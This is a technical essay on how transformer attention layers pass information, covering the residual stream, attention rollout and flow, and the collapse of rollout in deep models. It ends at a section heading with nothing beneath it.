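# Attention over attention in transformers: how later layers use what earlier layers attended to

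## What a later attention layer receives from an earlier one

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models are variants of it. Its distinguishing feature is attention. In each layer, and for each position in the text, the network computes a set of weights over the positions it may draw on, then mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The table of these weights is called an attention map. Attention maps are easy to plot, and people who plot them tend to read them as showing what the model treats as important.

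We can work out what one attention layer passes to the next from the equations, without an experiment. Whether a common description of transformers is right depends first on this. People often describe the attention maps as building on one another in sequence, as the layers do: the first layer weights the words, the next layer weights those weightings, and the picture of what is salient becomes finer with depth.

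### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

A text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. Vaswani and colleagues use $d = 512$ in their base model, and they add a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, because attention by itself does not account for order. Some later models instead encode position inside the attention computation. For a text of $n$ tokens, the result is an $n \times d$ matrix $X^0$ with one row per position.

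Every layer then has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an output of width $d$ and adds it:

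$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention output}_i^{l} + \text{MLP output}_i^{l}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by its own matrix and "writes" to it by adding its output. Layers have no other way to pass information to each other. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and the model computes its probabilities for the next token from these scores.

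Normalisation rescales the vectors to keep them at a manageable size. The 2017 design normalised after each addition, so its stream is a repeatedly rescaled sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how current models instead normalise a copy of the stream just before each part uses it, which leaves the sum itself unchanged. The equations below omit normalisation and constant terms, neither of which gives a later layer access to anything besides the stream.

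### What one attention head computes

An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, eight of them in the 2017 base model, each with its own map. A head first uses three matrices to take every $d$-wide vector down to a smaller width $d_h$, which is 64 in that model:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together fix how much $i$ draws on $j$, and the value is the content that $j$ supplies. The head takes the dot product of query and key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_h}$:

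$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Attention divides the dot product by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, and the division brings the variance back to 1.

A softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

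With two positions, scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position may draw only on itself and earlier positions, so later positions get a score of minus infinity and therefore a weight of zero. The $n \times n$ table $A$ is the head's attention map.

What the head does with the map takes three steps. It computes the value $v_j$ at every position, it adds the values up with the weights from row $i$ of the map, and it multiplies the total by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, that brings the result back to width $d$. All three steps are linear once the map is known, so they collapse into one line:

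$$h_i = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

For all positions at once, the head's output is $H = A X W_{OV}$. The attention map $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left and mixes positions, while the OV matrix $W_{OV}$ multiplies from the right and transforms the vector at every position in the same way. The query and key matrices also combine into one matrix in the scores, since $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is called the QK matrix.

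Each head has one matrix that determines where it attends and another that determines what it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so two heads could have identical attention maps and move quite different things. Both matrices are $d \times d$, but because each passes through the narrower width $d_h$, neither can have rank above $d_h$. In the 2017 base model, a head therefore copies at most 64 independent directions out of 512, and it doesn't copy information in the remaining directions even when the attention weight is close to 1.

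Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum of the separate outputs $H$, so each head adds its own contribution to the stream, independently of the other heads in its layer.

### No later layer reads an earlier map

Now put two layers together. After the first, the stream holds

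$$X^1 = X^0 + \sum_h A^{1,h} X^0 W_{OV}^{1,h} + \text{MLP output}$$

and a head in the second layer computes its map as

$$A^{2} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X^1\, W_{QK}^{2}\, (X^1)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The first layer's maps enter the second formula only through $X^1$, already multiplied by the content they moved and summed with everything else. The $n \times n$ table of weights is not passed beyond the head that computed it. Vaswani and colleagues specify this by taking queries, keys and values all from the previous layer's output. In *Evolving Attention with Residual Convolutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out that a standard transformer therefore generates each layer's map separately, with no explicit interaction between maps. They regard this as a defect, and both they and He, Ravula and colleagues (2020), in *RealFormer*, built variants that pass attention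 scores to later layers.

A head's output can lose information about its attention weights. Suppose a head attends to two tokens that have the same value vector $v$. Its weighted sum is $0.9v + 0.1v = v$ with weights (0.9, 0.1) and $0.1v + 0.9v = v$ with weights (0.1, 0.9). The head writes the same vector to the stream in both cases, so if nothing else differs, no later layer can compute anything that depends on which weights the head used, even though the two attention maps would look like opposites on a plot. This can also happen with different tokens, because $W_V$ takes 512 numbers down to 64, and two vectors that differ only in directions it discards have equal values.

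Different attention maps can give the same output even when the tokens' values differ. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version. The head mixes the rows of $T = X W_{OV}$, a matrix of rank at most $d_h$. When the text has more than $d_h$ tokens, some rows are therefore linear combinations of others, and there are nonzero changes $\tilde{A}$ to the attention map $A$ with $\tilde{A}T = 0$. Adding such a change leaves the output $AT$ unchanged.

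The new weights must still be positive and sum to 1 in each row. The sum requirement removes one dimension, which leaves at least $n - d_h - 1$ per row, or 63 for a text of 128 tokens and a head of width 64. Positivity removes no dimensions, because softmax weights are all above zero and a small enough change keeps them there, although the change may have to be very small if nearly all the weight is on one token. Infinitely many attention maps then give the same head output, and therefore the same model output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) restates the condition and treats it as a practical problem for longer inputs.

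A head's attention weights affect later layers through the mixture of values it outputs, but that mixture does not in general determine the weights. When the values of two tokens differ in a direction that $W_O$ keeps, shifting weight between them usually changes the head's output, and later layers can respond to the change.

Unlike a standard transformer layer, the network in *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses one attention distribution to weight others. The network, which predates transformers, fills in a missing word in a query about a document. It computes a distribution $\alpha(t)$ over the document's words for each query word $t$, and a distribution $\beta$ over the query words. Its final attention is the weighted sum $s = \sum_t \beta_t\, \alpha(t)$. For example, with two query words and a three-word document,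 if $\alpha(1) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, $\alpha(2) = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ and $\beta = (0.75, 0.25)$, then $s = (0.55, 0.175, 0.275)$. The network chooses its answer directly from $s$ by adding up the entries for each candidate word.

Some recent models replace the plain sum of the embedding and earlier layers' outputs with a weighted sum. In Attention Residuals, a 2026 design from the Kimi Team, a layer's input is $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$, where the $v_i$ are the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax over depth (*Depth Memory*, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses a more efficient form, in which layers weight the summed outputs of groups of four transformer blocks. This could fairly be called attention over the results of earlier attention, but the weights apply to output vectors, and later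 layers still don't receive the attention maps.

### Three readings of the claim

Layers in a standard transformer do not literally weight the weightings of earlier layers. People who say they do may still mean something true, and they could mean at least three things.

1. Multiplication. A later head moves content that an earlier head had already gathered, so the two sets of weights multiply. If a later head gives weight 0.5 to some position, and an earlier head had filled that position with content from another token at weight 0.8, the token's content arrives with a weight of 0.4 along that route.
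2. Redirection. What an earlier head moved becomes part of the vectors from which a later head computes its queries and keys, and so it changes where the later head attends.
3. Sharpening. Each map is a more concentrated version of the one before, so attention starts out spread over the text and closes in on the tokens that matter.

Multiplication follows from the algebra, because substituting $X^1$ into the second head's output gives a term containing $A^2 A^1$. That term may be too small to matter, since the later head's OV matrix may discard most of what the earlier head wrote. Redirection is possible because $X^1$ appears on both sides of the QK matrix, but a later head's attention pattern may not depend on the directions in which an earlier head writes. Nothing in the equations produces sharpening, so if it occurs, it is a result of training.

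Redirection and sharpening are easy to confuse, as an older network shows. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that answers questions about a picture by attending twice to a grid of 196 image regions. The first attention layer uses the question vector as its query and retrieves a weighted sum of image vectors. The system adds this sum to the question vector to form the second layer's query. This hand-built step is redirection, but the paper describes the result as sharpening. Asked what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle, the system first attends to the bicycle, the basket and what is in it, and then narrows its attention to the dogs.

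Adding an earlier head's output to a query can shift attention to a different key without narrowing it. For example, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a query of (2, 0), the unscaled scores are 2 and 0, and the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the earlier head's output adds (0, 4) to the query, the scores become 2 and 4 and the weights swap, so attention is just as concentrated as before but mostly on the second key.

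Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also claim that attention sharpens in large language models. In *PyramidKV*, a method for saving memory on long texts, they describe attention as scattered widely in the lower layers, then concentrated within particular documents, and finally focused on a few key tokens. They averaged the attention maps over all the heads in each layer, so individual heads could behave differently.

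Each reading requires different evidence. Testing multiplication means measuring how much of what a later head moves came through an earlier head, which depends on the OV matrices and the vectors as well as the maps. Redirection is a causal claim, so the direct test is to change what an earlier head contributes to a later head's queries or keys and see whether the later map changes. Testing sharpening means comparing maps at different depths. A common measure of spread is the entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij} \log_2 A_{ij}$, which is 3 bits for attention spread evenly over eight tokens and 0 for attention on a single token. *FlowCut* (2025), on making vision-language models more efficient, applies entropy layer by layer to an image encoder. The comparison also has to cover which tokens get the weight, because entropy can fall while the weight moves to different tokens, as when a map of (0.4, 0.3,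 0.2, 0.1) is followed by one of (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9).

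## Multiplying attention maps across layers

In the first layer, an attention map relates input tokens to each other, because each position holds the embedding of one token. From the second layer on, each position holds a mixture of information from different tokens, so a map relates positions rather than tokens. If a head in layer 9 puts a weight of 0.7 on position 2, it draws on whatever the residual stream holds there by then, some of which may have come from the token at position 5. To relate the map back to tokens, the mixing has to be traced through the earlier layers. The simplest method is to multiply the maps, which is also the most direct attempt to quantify the first reading of the claim, multiplication.

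### How mixed the positions are

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT, a 12-layer language model in which every position can attend to both earlier and later ones. They ran 408 examples through it and computed, for each position $j$ and layer $l$, the gradient of the vector $e_j^l$ with respect to each input embedding $x_i$. The size of the gradient shows how strongly a small change to token $i$ moves the vector at position $j$. Dividing by the total over all tokens gives a share:

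$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. That token was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but by the last two layers, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

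The tokens nevertheless stay recognisable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, then chose the nearest embedding among the tokens of the same text. This picked the right token 93% of the time. That is compatible with the 10.7% share, which is still large because the texts averaged 58 tokens and an even share would be under 2%. Recovering a token also takes only a distinctive trace of it, which may be a small part of the vector. So it is not absurd to label position 2 in layer 9 with the word that started there, but the weight on that position can't be read as the weight on that word.

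### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to convert weights on positions into weights on input tokens, both using only the attention maps. One of them, attention rollout, takes three steps.

1. Average the maps of all the heads in layer $l$ into one map $A^l$.
2. Replace it with $\tfrac12(I + A^l)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, to account for the residual stream.
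3. Multiply the results, with the latest layer on the left: $R = \tfrac12(I + A^L)\cdots\tfrac12(I + A^2)\,\tfrac12(I + A^1)$.

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token $j$ ends up at position $i$. For two layers, the entry $(A^2A^1)_{ij} = \sum_k A^2_{ik}A^1_{kj}$ multiplies the two weights on each route that content could take from $j$ to $i$ through an intermediate position $k$, then sums over all the routes. To study one head in a later layer, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's attention map by the rollout of the layers below it.

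The second step comes from a simplified picture of a layer. If the layer's output were just $AX$, the new stream would be $X + AX = (I + A)X$. Each row of $I + A$ sums to 2, so halving it gives weights that sum to 1.

In the exact equation, a layer adds $\sum_h A^h X W_{OV}^h$ plus the MLP's output. This reduces to the $AX$ assumed here if every OV matrix equals the identity divided by the number of heads and the MLP's output is zero. No ordinary head can meet the first condition, because its OV matrix has rank at most $d_h$ and the identity has rank $d$.

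Averaging the heads adds an assumption of its own. The product of two averaged maps equals the average of the products over all pairs of heads, one from each layer. With 12 heads per layer, rollout counts 144 pairs equally, whether or not the later head reads anything the earlier one wrote. (Finding the pairs that do work together, as virtual attention heads, requires the weights.)

### Attention flow

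Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same graph as rollout, with positions at each layer as nodes, but treats the entries of $\tfrac12(I + A^l)$ as the capacities of the edges. The score of token $j$ for position $i$ is the largest amount that can pass between them without exceeding any capacity, given that whatever enters an intermediate node must also leave it. A route with capacities 0.35 and 0.4 can carry 0.35, the smaller of the two, whereas rollout would multiply them to get 0.14.

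In deeper networks, several routes can share an edge, so their amounts can't simply be added, and a maximum-flow algorithm has to find the largest total. Abnar and Zuidema report that the computation grows in proportion to $L n^2$ for rollout and $L^2 n^4$ for flow, with $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its comparison of methods because it takes so much computation. Flow also may not give a definite value for the amount passing through a particular intermediate position, because there can be infinitely many ways to route the same largest total, as *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) points out for its own version.

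### Three tokens and two layers

Take a model that reads left to right, with three tokens and these averaged maps:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

How much does the third position draw on the first token? Layer 2's map alone gives 0.10. But the third position puts 0.7 on the second, which in layer 1 took 80% of its content from the first token. The plain product $A^2A^1$ adds up the three routes:

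$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.68$$

Rollout multiplies the third row of $\tfrac12(I + A^2)$, which is (0.05, 0.35, 0.6), by the first column of $\tfrac12(I + A^1)$, which is (1, 0.4, 0.05). This gives $0.05 + 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.22$. Flow adds the smaller number on each route, which gives $0.05 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.45$. The routes can be added because, with only two layers, they share no edges.

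The third position's weights on all three tokens are:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 alone | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Plain product | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Flow computes each score separately with the full capacity of the graph, so the scores sum to 1.70 and are not shares of a total. The methods also disagree about the ranking, which is more troubling. The plain product puts the first token far ahead, while the other three methods put it last. All four start from the same two maps, and nothing in the maps shows which ranking is right for a given model.

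The difference between 0.68 and 0.22 comes entirely from the weight on the residual path. Both methods multiply factors of the form $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to attention. The plain product uses $\lambda = 1$, and rollout uses $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If attention changed the stream only slightly in each layer, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the third position's weight on the first token would be about 0.025.

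### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a small model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural from the words before it. After "the key to the cabinets", a good model relies on "key" and ignores "cabinets". Their transformer had 6 layers of 8 heads, allowed tokens to attend to later positions, and was right 96% of the time. It made its prediction from an extra token, CLS, so they asked which words CLS depended on.

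As a yardstick they used blank-out: replace one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measure how far the probability of the correct answer moves. They then computed the rank correlation between these effects and the weights each method assigned, over 2,000 test sentences. The averages were:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
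| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow do far better than the raw map, and this is the result people usually cite. But the first layer's raw map, which involves no multiplication, scores 0.69. Against a second measure, the gradients of the output with respect to the input, the first layer's raw map scores 0.53, rollout through all six layers 0.54, and flow 0.61. The experiment shows that a late layer's raw map is a poor guide to input tokens and that rollout corrects most of this problem. It gives little reason to think that rollout improves on the first layer's raw map, although flow may.

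The results on larger models were weaker. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations with input gradients at the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, over 100 examples. Abnar and Zuidema also hid a pronoun and looked at which person BERT attended to when filling it in. Rollout and flow both matched the pronoun BERT preferred in "The author talked to Sara about [hidden] book", but only flow did in "Mary convinced John of [hidden] love". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* objected that none of these comparisons used a benchmark whose right answers were set independently of the network being studied.

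### Which part is attention over attention

Multiplying out the two-layer rollout separates the effects that it adds together:

$$\tfrac12(I + A^2)\,\tfrac12(I + A^1) = \tfrac14\left(I + A^1 + A^2 + A^2A^1\right)$$

The first term represents content that stayed in place across both layers. The next two represent content that one layer moved and the other left in place. Only $A^2A^1$ represents attention applied to the results of earlier attention. In the three-token example, the four terms contribute 0, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.17 to the third position's weight on the first token, so the product supplies 77% of the 0.22 total. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would supply only 27% of a much smaller total. This measure of how much the model multiplies attention therefore depends on $\lambda$, which rollout sets to one half regardless of the model.

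With $L$ layers, the expansion has $2^L$ terms, of which $\binom{L}{k}$ are of order $k$, meaning they are products of exactly $k$ maps. In a 24-layer model, the terms of orders 0 to 3 make up about 0.014% of rollout's weight, and most of the rest comes from products of around a dozen maps.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, separated these terms in 12 language models. Their first-order map is the average of all the layers' maps, their second-order map is the average of $A^jA^i$ over all pairs of layers with $j$ later than $i$, and so on. To test whether different models produce similar maps for the same text, they trained an image classifier on maps from some models to recognise which text had produced each map, then tested it on maps from a model it had never seen. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, which reads left to right,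 the classifier was right 27.9% of the time with full rollout, 52.6% with first-order maps, 67.1% with second-order and 76.5% with third-order. For ELECTRA-base, which attends in both directions, first-order maps did best at 95.2%, compared with 58.1% for third-order maps and 13.6% for full rollout.

Liang and colleagues also trained a small network to identify, from the maps alone, which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. With maps from BERT-base, it was right for 81.3% of words using the first-order map, 72.9% using the second-order map, 66.4% using the third-order map and 46.2% using full rollout. The order was the same for Qwen2, with smaller gaps.

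So short products carry information about the particular text, but full rollout obscures much of it with long products that look alike for every text. Liang and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention regardless of content, which stood out more at higher orders. However, their experiments test what an outside classifier can extract from the maps, and a second-order map could contain a lot of grammatical information that the model itself never uses.

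Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, came closer to what the model uses. They split a transformer's output into paths, each of which goes through one head or skips attention altogether in each layer. Unlike a term of rollout, a path keeps the OV matrices:

$$A^{h_L}\cdots A^{h_1}\,X\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\cdots W_{OV}^{h_L}$$

They trained three 6-layer models on small tasks (memorising random labels, sorting letters, and finding the points on the outer boundary of a set), then made predictions using only randomly chosen paths of the same length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, respectively. Accuracy fell as paths grew longer, to little better than guessing for the longer ones.

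In a 6-layer model, rollout gives two thirds of its weight to products of three or more maps, so it emphasizes the paths that these models relied on least. But the models were small, and a path that is useless alone may still matter in combination with others. I therefore don't think the result shows that multiplication is unimportant in large models.

Rollout cannot identify redirection because it takes the attention maps as given, without showing what produced them. The model computes the second-layer map, $A^2$, from $X^1$, which already includes the first layer's output. If the first layer changed where the second attended, that change is already part of $A^2$, even in the term where $A^2$ appears alone.

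### Why long products lose information

Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so the map is a row-stochastic matrix. Each row of the product $A^2A^1$ is therefore a weighted average of the rows of $A^1$, and these averages differ less from one another than the rows of $A^1$ do. As maps from more layers are multiplied together, the rows of the product tend to become identical, at which point every position has the same weights over the input tokens.

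The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far this has gone. For a row-stochastic matrix $P$, it is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j \lvert P_{ij} - P_{kj}\rvert$$

The coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when at least two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. Both maps in the three-token example have a coefficient of 0.9. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, here 0.81, and is often much smaller. For $A^2A^1$ it is 0.32. The identity matrix in rollout slows this decrease, and the two-layer rollout has a coefficient of 0.78.

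Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, applied this to rollout. They compared each row with the average of all $n$ rows and proved that the total difference is at most $2\frac{n-1}{n}\kappa$. A small coefficient therefore guarantees that every row is close to one common row. They then trained transformers of different depths to predict people's ages from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, using one token per variable. The rollout's coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20 layers. The deeper models' rollouts had lost nearly all distinctions between positions, but accuracy hardly changed, with 68% to 70% of the variance in age explained at every depth.

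Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found the same in a widely used model, DINOv2-L. This 24-layer vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Its rollout, averaged over 512 images, had a coefficient of 0.0022. By the theorem of Biccari and colleagues, the weights for any patch therefore differ from the common row by less than 0.0044 in total. Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, but a bound that Rola computed for each image averaged 0.065, so the rollouts of single images are not far from collapse either.

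People use DINOv2-L's patch vectors to label the objects in an image pixel by pixel and to estimate depth from a single photograph. If rollout described the model correctly, every patch would end up with nearly the same vector and neither use would work, so the collapse comes from rollout, not the model.

Vectors do collapse towards being identical in a network of attention layers alone, without the other parts of a transformer. Dong and colleagues proved that this happens much faster than it would with a product of fixed matrices. The collapse speeds up because more similar vectors produce more similar queries, which make the rows of the next map more alike, and that map brings the vectors closer still. In their bound, the remaining difference between positions is cubed at every layer, up to a constant. With a constant of 1, a difference of 0.5 would shrink to 0.125, then to about 0.002,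 then to less than a hundred-millionth.

They then removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, and the vectors collapsed within a few layers, which did not happen in the intact models. The residual stream evidently prevents collapse in a real model far better than the $\tfrac12 I$ term does in a rollout.

A small example of Rola's suggests why. Suppose two positions each attend entirely to the other. The attention map $A$ swaps their content and has a coefficient of 1, but every entry of $\tfrac12(I + A)$ is $\tfrac12$, so under rollout the two positions become identical after one layer. A real head would leave $x_1 + x_2W_{OV}$ at the first position and $x_2 + x_1W_{OV}$ at the second. These differ by $(x_1 - x_2)(I - W_{OV})$, which is generally nonzero, so the positions stay distinct unless the OV matrix leaves $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged.

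### The pull towards the first token

In a model that reads left to right, the common row puts all its weight on the first token. The first position can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches the first token stays there, while every later position passes some of its weight to earlier positions in each layer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network of such attention layers, without residual connections and with bounded weights, the product converges on the first token exponentially fast with depth, whatever the text. In the three-token example, adding three more layers with the same map as layer 2 would raise the third position's weight on the first token from 0.68 to 0.97 in the plain product.

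Abnar and Zuidema warned about this in 2020. They tested only models without the left-to-right restriction, and advised correcting for how many positions each token can attend to before applying rollout or flow to a model with it. The restriction also distorts the Dobrushin coefficient. The first row is always (1, 0, 0, ...), so the coefficient largely measures how much the other positions attend to the start of the text. Rola excluded models with the restriction from the study for this reason.

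Large language models don't depend on their first token alone, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to the residual weight. They let $\lambda$ vary by layer and prove, under conditions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, that the product collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda$s grows without limit as layers are added, but keeps some weight on later tokens if the sum stays finite. Rollout falls under the first case because its $\lambda$ is constant at $\tfrac12$.

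Herasimchyk and colleagues also estimated the $\lambda$s from the forward pass of pretrained models and compared the resulting rollouts with the measured influence of each position, averaged over many texts. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.62 for attention maps alone and 0.09 with the estimated $\lambda$s. Using the constant $\tfrac12$ was about as inaccurate as leaving out the residual path.

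That is strong evidence against the one-half, but the improvement to 0.09 also came from another change. For models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, Herasimchyk and colleagues also built the value and output matrices into their maps. Their test also measures the average influence of a position, such as the tenth from the end, and a method can get that right but misjudge which word matters in a particular sentence.

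### When rollout is still worth computing

Rollout leaves out the OV matrices, normalisation and the MLPs, all of which change content as it passes through the model. It also gives one set of weights for all possible outputs, so it cannot separate the words that favour "his" from those that favour "her". Its weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against an answer.

Rollout takes almost no extra compute once the attention maps are available, and it can suggest which tokens to test. Biccari and colleagues compared rollout's ranking of their 72 variables with the ranking from a gradient-based method that estimates each variable's effect on the prediction. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, but the correlation between the complete rankings was close to zero. It is reasonable to use rollout to pick a few candidates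 and then remove them one at a time to see whether the output changes. This approach is best suited to a shallow model that attends in both directions, like the one Abnar and Zuidema started with.

In a deeper model, it makes sense to compute the Dobrushin coefficient first. If it is close to zero, the rows of the rollout are nearly identical, so the rollout gives almost no information specific to any one position. The common row may still be informative because it need not be uniform. For example, every row could put all its weight on the same token. In the age-prediction models, the common row was several times further from uniform after training than before, so training had affected the product even where the differences between positions were gone.

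## Correcting the maps for what is moved

Rollout leaves out the vector that each attention weight multiplies, which may be long or close to zero. Since 2020, researchers have corrected the maps for this in stages, partly in response to a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. That dispute began with networks that were not transformers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

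Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a vector at each step. Their main models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) that read the text in both directions and produce a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each word, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

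Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between weights and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden vectors fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases.

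Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately raised the correlation on film reviews to about 0.65. The paper's explanation is that an LSTM's hidden vector for one word can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on that word alone. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the network outputs one number, so we should expect many weightings to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention could provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

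"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention. Making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. Finding other weights that give the same prediction on the news task therefore proves little.

Next, they took weights from several sources, froze them, and trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation to classify texts using those weights. Its F1 scores were:

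| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversarial LSTMs, which were complete networks, to reproduce the original model's predictions while attending differently. These LSTMs could match the original model's F1 score on all four tasks with substantially different attention weights, but the simple network usually performed poorly when given those weights.

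Jain and Wallace's experiment shows that, given the hidden vectors, the prediction often doesn't depend on the exact weights, so a plot of the weights can't be the only explanation of a prediction. But the frozen-weights test shows that the weights reflect which words are useful for the task, although the LSTM may not have relied on a generally useful word in a particular text. The adversarial LSTMs show that another network could attend to different words and reach the same answer, but they don't show what the original network did.

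These results come from one attention layer that feeds a classifier directly. A transformer has many heads, later layers that process their outputs, and a residual path around them, so neither side's results necessarily apply to it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model instructed not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. Averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

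### Scaling each weight by the vector moved

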